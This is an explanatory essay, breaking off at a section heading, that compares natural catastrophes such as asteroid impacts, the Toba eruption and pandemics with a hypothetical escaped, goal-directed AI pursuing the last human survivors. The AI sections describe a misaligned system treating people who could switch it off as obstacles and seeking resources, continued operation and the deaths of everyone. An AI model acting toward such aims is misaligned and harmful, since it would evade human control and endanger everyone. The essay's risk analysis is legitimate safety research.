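# Reaching the last human survivors: a goal-directed AI compared with natural catastrophes

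## The gap between mass death and extinction

Human extinction means that no living human remains. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but need not kill everyone, and forecasters commonly set the threshold at more than 10% of people dead within five years. Researchers tend to study the two together because the same causes are proposed for both: asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. But extinction requires far more deaths than a global catastrophe does, and a process that could cause a catastrophe may have no way of killing everyone.

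Many people think the difference between mass death and extinction matters morally. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. His argument partly motivates 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a 2021 interview about how humanity might recover from a collapse.

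The gap between mass death and extinction also matters for working out which threats could cause extinction. An asteroid strike or a natural pandemic is a blind catastrophe, meaning a harmful process that does not respond to where survivors are or what they do. An AI system that had escaped human control and had the goal of killing everyone would be a pursuer, an agent that aims to leave no survivors and changes its actions according to what it observes. A pursuer might be able to kill the people a blind catastrophe would leave alive. Simple arithmetic shows how many people that would be.

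### Ten steps to zero

The world had about 8.3 billion people in July 2026, according to JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a note from a Japanese government research institute that draws on UN data. (The projection in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) is 8.2 billion. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

If a catastrophe killed 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people, 83 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. If 99% of the survivors then died, 830,000 people would still be alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND, likewise calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

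Reducing today's population of 8.3 billion to a single person would take almost ten successive cuts of 90%. A catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity makes only two of those cuts. A death toll is a poor guide to how close an event came to extinction, because nearly all the deaths come at the start (the first cut kills about 7.5 billion people, the ninth about 75). The cuts need not be equally hard. Later ones might be easier if the survivors are already starving, or much harder because the people still alive after several cuts are disproportionately those the process had trouble reaching.

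Suppose each person has the same small chance *s* of surviving, independently of everyone else. In a population of *N*, the expected number of survivors is *Ns*, and the chance that nobody survives is close to exp(−*Ns*). If *N* is 8.3 billion and *s* is one in a million, about 8,300 people survive, and the chance of extinction is effectively zero. For extinction to have a 50% chance, *s* would have to fall to about one in 12 billion.

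However, people's chances of survival are not independent. Members of a family may shelter in the same cellar, for example. If a single condition (a common cause), such as years of global darkness, can make many groups of survivors die out together, extinction can be far more likely than the formula implies. An account of how everyone dies therefore has to supply either a common cause that nobody escapes or a reason why each remaining person's chances of survival are so extraordinarily low.

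### Too few to recover

Zero survivors may not be the right threshold for extinction, because a species can be past saving while some of its members are still alive. Several writers set the threshold well above zero.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes mass death from extinction, which it defines strictly as the absence of any living member of *Homo sapiens*. A population that can no longer reproduce itself is not yet extinct, and the claim that it will become extinct requires further assumptions about biology, the remaining technology and what the survivors might do. The paper also distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which people could outlive indefinitely. Luisa Rodriguez made a similar distinction in 2020, when she studied how likely a collapse would be to lead fairly directly to extinction and set aside the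 chance that survivors would merely stagnate.

Conservation biologists define a minimum viable population as the size above which a population has a specified probability of persisting for a specified period, so the number depends on the probability and period chosen. One rule of thumb, due to Franklin, is that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Effective size is a genetic measure and is usually much smaller than a headcount. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* converts the long-term figure into roughly 2,500 to 5,000 individuals, and cites a median estimate of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations, from Reed and colleagues.

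Work on Neanderthals, the nearest thing to a test case, shows how uncertain these numbers are. *Living on the edge* counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, on the grounds that it could no longer recover. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* found that simulated populations risked dying out from inbreeding and chance only when they started with 50 individuals, at least when the model used the severity of inbreeding measured in modern humans. Populations that started with 100 or more generally survived. The two figures differ a hundredfold for the same species, although the 5,000 was an assumption built into a model, while the 50 was a result.

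For humans, Vermeer puts the minimum at a few thousand. Rodriguez suggested in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. Forecasters need a threshold that someone could in principle check. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament on existential risk, reports that its forecasters counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the population by 95% or more. A 95% decline is sometimes used as a proxy for extinction, but it falls far short of it.

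| Threshold | People alive | Share dead | Tenfold reductions from 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (Hadshar) | 7.5 billion | 10% | 0.05 |
| 95% loss (Metaculus) | 415 million | 95% | 1.3 |
| 99% loss | 83 million | 99% | 2 |
| 99.99% loss | 830,000 | 99.99% | 4 |
| Extinction, as forecast (Hadshar) | 5,000 | 99.99994% | 6.2 |
| Possible recovery (Wiblin and Harris) | 300 | 99.999996% | 7.4 |
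| Last person | 1 | all but one | 9.9 |

Accepting the 5,000 threshold shortens a pursuer's task substantially, by between three and four of its ten steps, but more than six remain. A low total could also be worse than it looks, because the survivors may not all be in one place. If 5,000 people are split into a hundred groups of 50 with no contact between them, each group has to survive on its own until it meets another. However, people who know they are among the last have a strong reason to look for others, which the animals in the conservation studies did not.

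### Three layers of defence and five endings

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that many damaging processes pose essentially no risk of extinction because they would have to get through three layers of defence. The first is prevention, as people tend to notice and discourage activities that harm them. The second is response, the effort to contain a catastrophe before it becomes global. The third is resilience. People live scattered over the planet, some out of contact for months at a time or with several years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

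The probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction within some period is then a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With the invented values *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.01, their product *p* is one in 5,000. If *e* were 0.5 instead, *p* would be one in 100.

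Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula mainly to decide where to spend money. Halving any one factor halves *p*, so they advise looking for the factor that can be halved the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 because there is no small early stage at which to respond, so effort should go into deflection beforehand and food supplies afterwards.

They then sort risks by how they get past the last layer, which they call the endgame. Some kill everyone directly. A *ubiquity* risk is present everywhere that people are or plausibly could be, and their example is a deadly gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet. A *vector* risk travels with people, as a pandemic does. To cause extinction by itself, it would also have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples.

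Other risks are indirect and make long-term survival impossible. In a *habitat* risk, the environment stops supporting human life, for instance because an asteroid has thrown up enough dust to prevent farming for many years. In a *capability* risk, people lose something they need as a society. For instance, civilisation might collapse and never recover, and centuries later the remaining people might die from a threat that a technologically advanced society could easily have avoided. These classes are defined by how humanity dies out, so one cause can belong to more than one class. A nuclear war is a habitat risk if a nuclear winter kills the survivors and a capability risk if the collapse of civilisation does.

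Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the fifth class, *agency risk*, by elimination. A direct risk that is not everywhere and that people do not carry with them would have to arrive by chance at every place where somebody is. They set this aside as too unlikely, which leaves extinction through deliberate actors trying to reach everybody.

They attach no number to the luck, but it depends on how many survivor groups there are, how likely each is to be hit, and whether their fates are independent. If a process hits each of 100 groups independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that it hits all of them is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about one in 38,000. If the probability per group is 99%, the chance rises to 37%, which is hardly extraordinary. With 1,000 groups at the same 99%, it falls to about one in 23,000. So the argument is strong where survivors are in many separate places and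 their fates are independent, and much weaker where few groups are left or a common cause links them. The habitat class already covers the most obvious common cause.

A deliberate actor relies less on luck to reach every group of survivors, because it can try again when it misses one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues claim only that deliberate intent "may make it easier" to defeat resilience, since the actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. The actor could be human or another intelligence, including a machine. They also allow for an actor that tries to reach everyone for another reason and kills them by accident.

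The boundary between direct and indirect risks blurs near the bottom of the table above. Something that kills 99.9999% of people leaves about 8,300 alive, so strictly, to cause extinction, it must also destroy their ability to recover. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that anything so lethal must have had a way to reach essentially everyone, and we still have to explain how it did so.

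### The chance of extinction, given a catastrophe

One example of agency risk is an AI agent that kills humans before they can interfere with its objectives. Whether it could kill everyone is a question about *e*, the probability of extinction once prevention and response have both failed and a large share of humanity is dead. How much higher is *e* if an AI is pursuing the survivors than if the cause is an asteroid?

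Forecasts give a rough idea of *e* for a more familiar threat. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions) gave a median of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from the same cause. Dividing the second by the first gives an implied *e* of a little under 2%. This estimate is crude because a ratio of medians need not match what any one forecaster believed. It also depends on where the catastrophe threshold is set. Killing just over 10% of people is only a twentieth of one tenfold reduction on a log scale, so the 2% covers nearly the whole gap between mass death and extinction. Starting from 99% dead would give a higher *e* for the same war.

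The end date also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki note that avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it for good. A threat that is over in a week and one that lasts for decades could have the same *e* after a month but very different values after a century.

The value of *e* may also depend on what happened in the earlier stages, because it is a conditional probability and the catastrophe is evidence about its cause. An AI system that had already beaten human prevention and response would presumably be capable, and estimates of what it could do next should take that into account. This raises *e* for AI, but by less if the system caused the disaster through one lucky attack than if it outmanoeuvred its opponents for months, since sustained success is stronger evidence of capability.

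A misaligned AI is an AI system whose objectives differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because the developers specified a goal badly, or because the system learned something in training that led to unexpected behaviour elsewhere. Misalignment does not require consciousness or hatred. The usual worry, as Sienicki and Sienicki explain it, is that more resources and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a system might act to secure them even though neither was its goal. People who could switch it off would then be an obstacle. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist control, and a misaligned system could easily have aims for which the last few thousand people on Earth are irrelevant.

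Whether an AI would aim to kill everyone is therefore a separate question, with its own literature. Vermeer's team at RAND set it aside and studied only whether an AI could succeed if it tried. If we likewise assume that an AI has this aim, and also that most people are already dead, the remaining question is whether it could find and reach the survivors.

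## Why asteroids and eruptions leave survivors

Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill most of their victims indirectly. The blast destroys only one region, but dust, soot or sulphur rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight around the world for months or years, so the surface cools and crops fail. The light returns once the material falls back to the ground. Whether anyone survives until then depends on how dark and cold it gets, how long that lasts, and how much conditions vary from place to place.

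### A large impact, from blast to recovery

The best-studied case is the asteroid that hit Mexico's Yucatán peninsula 66 million years ago. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) describes an object 10 to 15 km across that left the Chicxulub crater, which is about 200 km wide. The impact probably wiped out around 75% of all species.

The impact pulverised the granite under the crater into fine dust. Wildfires and burning hydrocarbons from the rock produced soot. Sulphur-rich rock vaporised, and the gases formed sulphate aerosol, a haze of tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. If enough of this material is in the air, plants stop growing. UCAR's *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* puts the threshold for photosynthesis at about 1% of normal daylight. That is about 10,000 times brighter than full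 moonlight, so people could still see well when it was too dark for crops to grow.

Researchers disagree about which material caused the darkness. *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (Senel, Kaskes and colleagues, 2023) based its climate simulations on grain sizes from a deposit in North Dakota. In its model the dust stayed up for 15 years, helped to cool the planet by as much as 15 °C and shut down photosynthesis for almost two years. Senel told Discover, in *Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs*, that soot and sulphur had weaker or only regional effects on photosynthesis, lasting less than six months. *Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Tabor and colleagues, 2020) found that only soot could block enough light to stop photosynthesis for many months. Both studies put the shutdown at almost two years, and its length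 matters more to anyone living on stored food than which material caused it.

The cooling is harder to estimate. Rodiouchkina and colleagues list two climate studies that started from the same estimate of the sulphur released. One gave a cooling of 2–8 °C and the other 27–30 °C, with full recovery only after about 30 years. The team's own measurements of sulphur in the rock layer from the time of the impact suggest a release of about 67 billion tonnes, roughly a fifth of the previous best estimate, and therefore a milder winter.

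Even a much smaller asteroid would damage harvests worldwide. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* models objects roughly 500 to 700 metres across. In the worst case, the planet cools by 4 °C, rainfall drops by 15%, plant growth on land falls by 36%, and the cold lasts more than four years. That could well cause a globally catastrophic famine. However, nearly two thirds of normal plant growth would continue, and some people would have access to it.

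The damage from Chicxulub was also uneven. Tabor and colleagues identify polar coasts and the nearby open ocean as the places where the climate probably changed least. *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020) points out that plants and animals there were already used to cold and low light. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* (Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues, 2016) concludes nearly the opposite, placing the worst cold at middle and high latitudes and drought with milder cooling closer to the equator. The two accounts cannot both be right about where the refuges were, but both conclude that some places were less affected than others.

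### Toba and the people who lived through it

*Homo sapiens* has never experienced an impact like Chicxulub, but it lived through the very large eruption of Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, cite estimates that Toba erupted 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of magma over 9 to 14 days.

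An eruption of this size can bury the surrounding area in rock and magma and spread ash over a continent, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*. The global danger comes from sulphur dioxide, which forms the same reflective haze as after an impact. Black, Lamarque and colleagues (2021), in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption*, ran 42 simulations of the eruption, varying the season, the height of the plume and the amount of sulphur. At its lowest, the average global temperature had fallen by 2.3 °C with 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and by 4.1 °C with 2,000 million tonnes. Ten times the sulphur caused less than twice the cooling because droplets grow larger in a denser cloud, and larger droplets fall out sooner and block sunlight less efficiently.

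The cooling peaked within 6 to 30 months. In the high-sulphur runs, it stayed above 2 °C for up to five years and was still about 1 °C after ten, because the oceans were slow to warm again.

Regions differed widely from these averages. In the high-sulphur runs, parts of interior North America and Eurasia cooled by more than 8–10 °C. In nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and India, the chance that a year's average fell by more than 4 °C was under 5%. The oceans moderated the cooling, especially in the Southern Hemisphere. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* found a similar pattern after a smaller eruption, with large islands cooling less than continental sites at the same latitude. Rainfall in India could still have dropped sharply.

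Sediment evidence suggests that the effects in Africa were even milder. Park and colleagues examined mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where one light and one dark layer form each year. Just above a 0.3 mm band of glass shards from Toba, the layers record a drought of less than two years. They put the cooling at no more than 1 °C, with a best maximum estimate of about 0.5 °C. Normal variation in the local climate over the surrounding 450 years was at least as large.

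Archaeologists have found evidence of people living in several places both before and after the Toba eruption. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, found Toba's glass at two sites nine kilometres apart on the south coast. This let them compare human activity immediately before and after the ash fell, and they found that people flourished throughout. People lived at the sites continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago, according to the University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption*.

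People in the lowlands of north-west Ethiopia had a harder time, but they adapted. UT Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* describes a site there where the dry season seems to have grown longer after the eruption. As the waterholes shrank, fish became easier to catch, and people ate more of them.

The Indian evidence is weaker. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, report the same kind of stone tools at Dhaba from before and after the eruption. But they found only six volcanic glass shards there, and they cannot rule out that researchers carried the shards in from thicker ash deposits nearby.

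Some groups may not have survived. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in the record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that the Toba eruption may have contributed to a local extinction, though a 20,000-year gap is too long to attribute confidently to one eruption. The older theory that Toba reduced all of humanity to a small remnant is now poorly supported. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that most of our great ape relatives show no population crash at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

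We can't tell from this how many people died, and there is too little evidence from Europe and Siberia, where Neanderthals and Denisovans faced much worse cold, to judge how they fared. A similar eruption today would also damage farming in the northern interiors, which far more people now depend on. It could kill a great many people and still leave large parts of Africa habitable.

### Why the danger passes

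Dust and droplets fall out of the air at a rate that depends on their size, their height and the weather, not on what the survivors do. A group hiding in a cave faces the same winter as a group broadcasting its position by radio, and nothing replaces the dust once it has settled.

Survivors of a natural catastrophe need only last until the danger fades, although some will run out of food first. Suppose each group of survivors initially dies out at a rate of *h* per year, and this rate then falls exponentially with a time constant of *T* years. The chance that a group is never killed is exp(−*hT*), which is 13.5% if *h* is 1 and *T* is 2. If the rate stayed at 1 per year, the chance of lasting even ten years would be exp(−10), or about one in 22,000.

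### Independent groups and common causes

If 1,000 groups are alive when an impact or eruption darkens the sky, and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving until sunlight returns, an average of ten will survive. The chance that all of them die is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, so the species would almost certainly survive even though each group is very likely to die.

The probability of extinction is as low as 0.004% almost entirely because each group's survival is assumed to be independent of the others'. If there is also a 1% chance that the winter is too severe for anyone to survive, the probability rises to just over 1%. Changing each group's odds somewhat would then barely affect the total, because more than 99% of it comes from the severe winter.

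The groups' 1% chances of surviving can also depend on a common cause. Suppose researchers are unsure how long the darkness will last. If it is short, each group has a 2% chance of surviving, and if it is long, no group survives. With even odds between the two, each group still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability of extinction is now about 50%.

Limited food could be a common cause of this kind. If every group has 18 months of food and the darkness lasts 20, they all starve, whether there are a thousand groups or a million. In practice some groups have more food than others or can fish, and that variety protects the species better than numbers alone.

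The climate before an impact is another condition that everyone shares. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* models a Chicxulub-scale impact that releases 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide. That contains about 100 billion tonnes of sulphur, near the top of the range that Rodiouchkina and colleagues consider plausible for the real impact. In the model, the whole planet freezes over if the impact happens in the climate of the last ice age, when the global average was 8.3 °C, but not in the pre-industrial climate, when it was 15.1 °C. Today's climate is even warmer, so this particular threat to everyone at once looks unlikely now.

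### How large an impact would leave nobody?

A natural catastrophe can still kill everyone if it is large enough. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, sets the size for an asteroid at about 100 km across. At 30 km per second, such an asteroid would carry about 4.7 × 10^26 joules, a thousand times the energy of a 10 km asteroid with the same speed and density. Salotti chose this size because earlier modelling found that an impact with this much energy would kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans.

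Within a minute, a fireball would burn almost everything up to 4,800 km away. Debris would rain down worldwide, hot rock vapour would surround the planet, and temperatures would rise by up to several hundred degrees. As the heat escaped, dust would keep the surface dark, and a winter lasting centuries would follow.

Salotti calls extinction after a giant comet impact "highly probable though not totally sure". People would have at most about six years' warning, enough time to dig shelters, and many of these might survive the first hours. Their occupants would then have to survive underground for decades or longer. Salotti expects them to fail eventually, perhaps because they cannot replace a pump on the surface, run short of water or fall into conflict, but concedes that the exact cause is unclear. The shelters might fail for different reasons, but all would be under the same strain for the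 same length of time, so their chances of survival would be far from independent.

Salotti estimates the chance of a giant comet hitting Earth in the next hundred years at about 2 in a trillion. We would usually have centuries of warning before a giant asteroid hit, which Salotti thinks is long enough to settle Mars.

Others worry about much smaller impacts. Salotti holds that a 10 km asteroid would leave safe places on Earth, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat asteroids above 5 km as potential threats to human survival. One of them, the philosopher Toby Ord, takes a similar view elsewhere of an impact the size of Chicxulub. They disagree partly because Salotti asks what would leave no safe place at all, while the others ask when extinction becomes a serious possibility. Salotti also relies on earlier literature for the 10 km claim and does not analyze impacts between 10 and 100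 km, a range over which the energy grows a thousandfold. The true threshold could lie well inside that range.

A deadly gamma-ray burst is a ubiquity risk, so it would also reach people without having to find them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an estimated frequency of one burst every 170 million years, but they don't imply that each would cause extinction.

### What our survival so far tells us

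Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer the risk of natural extinction from how long humanity has survived, which accounts for hazards nobody has thought of as well as known ones. If natural causes bring extinction at a constant rate of *μ* per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 1,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be exp(−200), which is effectively zero, so the rate must be much lower.

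How much lower depends on how big a fluke one is willing to accept. If we rule out rates at which our survival would be less than a one-in-a-million event, the limit is *μ* = ln(1,000,000)/200,000, or about one in 14,000 per year. If we rule out anything less likely than one in ten, it is one in 87,000. Longer track records give tighter limits:

| Track record | Limit if survival was at least a 1-in-10 event | Limit if survival was at least a 1-in-a-million event |
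|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, conservative date) | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

One objection is that only a species that has survived can look back at its own history, so perhaps the extinction rate is high and we were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by supposing that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could calculate the rate. They model that step in four ways.

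In the simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it is extremely unlikely in any given year, the one-in-a-million limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the one-in-ten limit by a factor of less than 2. This is because if extinction usually came quickly, most of the few species that became observers would have done so quickly too, and would look back on a shorter history than ours.

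The argument fails if becoming an observer takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Every observer would then have a long history whatever the extinction rate, so that history would be almost no evidence about the rate. Models in which becoming an observer gets much likelier with time, or requires many steps in sequence, can come close to this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible because they make an early start almost impossible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed timetable, but it concerns tools and art, and science might have taken longer regardless.

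Evidence that does not depend on our own survival also fits comfortably within the limits. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of up to 1.8 per million species-years. Human-like species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

However, the limit applies to the overall risk *p*, not to *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Natural extinction could be rare because people tend to survive catastrophes or because catastrophes seldom happen. For impacts, our history mostly supports the second explanation. Asteroids of 5 km or more hit Earth about once every 6 million years, so the genus *Homo* has probably never experienced one. Mehta and Stahl (2022), in *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, estimate that an impact like Chicxulub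 happens about once every 100 million years.

Eruptions are a better test of *e*. By one estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, so our species has lived through about 12. If each had carried a 17% chance of extinction, we would still have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of surviving them all, so our survival alone doesn't rule out a fairly high *e*. (Another estimate has them 1.1 million years apart, in which case we have little record to go on.) After the Toba eruption, the cold was uneven and people kept living in the milder places, which is a stronger reason to think *e* is low for eruptions.

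The limits also assume that natural risks have stayed constant or declined. Modern technology could make some of them worse, for example if a country mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliated. The limits also do not cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that estimates of human-made risks are far more speculative because there is no long track record to base them on.

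## Why natural pandemics die out before their hosts do

A pathogen, such as a virus, has no aim, so it reaches a survivor only if an infected person, an animal or something contaminated happens to carry it there. A pandemic still looks harder to outlast than an impact winter, because dust thins out as it falls, while a pathogen multiplies in every person it infects. It also evolves, so people who became immune in the first year may not be immune to the version that reaches them in the third.

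### How many people an epidemic misses

The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If *R*₀ is below 1, an outbreak shrinks. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow into an epidemic, but the epidemic slows as more of each patient's contacts are immune or dead. Once the average patient infects fewer than one new person, cases decline, and they reach zero before everyone has caught the disease.

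A short calculation gives the share of people who escape. Call this share *s*, in a population of *N*. By the end, *N*(1 − *s*) people have had the disease, and each has passed it on *R*₀ times on average, if we count the wasted transmissions to people who had already had it. That makes *R*₀*N*(1 − *s*) transmissions. If they land on people at random, the average person receives *R*₀(1 − *s*) of them. When random events average *m* per person, the share of people who experience none is exp(−*m*), and here the people who receive none are exactly those who escape. So:

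*s* = exp(−*R*₀(1 − *s*))

Epidemiologists call this the final-size relation. Because *s* appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve it is to put a guess into the right-hand side and repeat with each result. For *R*₀ = 2, a guess of 0.1 gives 0.165, which then gives 0.188, and the values settle at 0.203, so about 20% of people never catch the disease.

The table applies the relation to a world of 8.3 billion people. The last two columns add the people who catch the disease and recover.

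| *R*₀ | Share who escape infection | People who escape | Alive if 90% of the infected die | Alive if 99% of the infected die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion | 2.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 5 | 0.7% | 58 million | 880 million | 140 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 380,000 | 830 million | 83 million |

A sufficiently contagious disease could infect almost everyone. The number of people who escape infection would fall below 5,000 at an *R*₀ of about 14, and to one at about 23. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, usually range from 12 to 18. The larger obstacle to killing everyone is that some infected people recover. With an *R*₀ of 5 or more, most of the survivors in the table had the disease and recovered. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, a pandemic would need an *R*₀ above 14 and would also have to kill all but about one in 1.7 million of the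 people it infected.

The relation depends on strong assumptions. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists them: the epidemic starts from one infected person, each transmission reaches a randomly chosen member of the population, everyone is equally susceptible, and the average patient transmits to *R*₀ others. The relation is the same even if a few patients cause most of the infections, as long as the average is still *R*₀. Real populations do not mix at random, and their members are not equally susceptible.

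### Resistance and caution

When people differ in how easily they catch a disease, the most susceptible tend to catch it first, so the people still uninfected are increasingly those who are hard to infect. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible.

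If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are somewhat below average and a few are far above it, the paper's equations reduce to *s* = 1/*R*₀, where *s* is the share of people who escape infection. With an *R*₀ of 10, 10% of people escape, or 830 million, compared with 380,000 in the uniform case. The exponential distribution is used here because it makes the algebra easy, and nobody knows what the right distribution would be for a future disease. If some people are completely resistant, *s* can never fall below their share of the population, however contagious the disease is. One fully resistant person in 100,000 would mean at least 83,000 survivors.

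The early growth of an epidemic would not reveal any of this. *On the spread of epidemics in a closed heterogeneous population* (2008) shows that variation of this kind leaves *R*₀ unchanged and affects only the epidemic's final size.

*Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model* (2023) found that variation in how many contacts people have sometimes makes an outbreak larger, because it raises the epidemic's peak as well as shortening the epidemic. When the model also included unequal susceptibility, though, this reduced the outbreak's size by more than the variation in contacts increased it.

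Inherited resistance also becomes more common after each wave. A contagious cancer threatens Tasmanian devils with extinction, and their very low genetic diversity should make them more vulnerable. Yet *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) reports rapid evolution in the devils' genes related to disease resistance. Human generations are much longer, so such evolution would help people only against a disease that lasted many decades.

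People can change their behaviour much faster than their genes. The derivation above assumes that a person is equally likely to catch the disease from any patient, early or late in the epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this assumption fails if people take precautions once they see many others falling ill, because later patients then infect fewer people. People might drop their precautions when cases fall, but they would have an unusually strong reason to continue if the disease was killing most of its victims.

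### Isolation and the two Samoas

Random mixing is the assumption that matters most for extinction. With an *R*₀ of 10, the final-size relation predicts that fewer than one person on an island of 10,000 will escape infection, even though everyone there would escape if no infected traveller ever landed.

In the 1918 influenza pandemic, Western Samoa (now Samoa) lost 19–22% of its population, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*. In neighbouring American Samoa, the US governor imposed a strict quarantine on ships. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, calls the difference in deaths between the two the most striking example of what maritime quarantine could do. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 island jurisdictions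 and found that the four that delayed or excluded the virus by strict quarantine had lower excess death rates than the others.

Eleven jurisdictions is a small sample, and those that managed to run a quarantine may have differed from the rest in other ways. Sources also disagree about how complete the protection was. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* concludes that quarantine appeared to keep the 1918–19 pandemic out of American Samoa. But the study of Pacific influenza surveillance states that all four places eventually had infections after they lifted their quarantines, and that only the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji seem to have avoided the pandemic entirely. Even if quarantine only delayed infection by months or years, the delay was valuable.

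Elsewhere, quarantine mostly failed in 1918. Many countries acted after the virus had arrived, or let in infected travellers who did not yet have symptoms. Australia started quarantine early enough to keep the deadly second wave out until December 1918, which also helped to protect the islands that relied on its supply ships.

How strict a quarantine has to be depends on how the disease spreads. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, model what happens when infected people arrive in a large community where nobody is immune. If the average patient infects two others and patients vary only by chance, one arrival starts an epidemic about 80% of the time. If a few patients cause most of the infections, as with COVID-19, most chains of infection soon die out. With the variation that Roberts and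 colleagues use, the chance that one arrival starts an epidemic works out at about 16%. Ten such arrivals would raise it to 83%. So a village that gets one infected visitor a year may well avoid an epidemic that would reach a busy port.

Isolation can also make epidemics worse, because people cut off for generations lack immunity to diseases that are common elsewhere. *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* links this lack of immunity to the severity of past epidemics. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed 90% of the indigenous population. Going from 8.3 billion people to the last person would take about ten successive reductions of that size.

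Isolation is also rarer now. By 2009 commercial airlines flew to every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, which made a timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. A pandemic that was killing most people would surely stop flights, but perhaps not before infected passengers had landed.

### Fade-out, and the species that disease has destroyed

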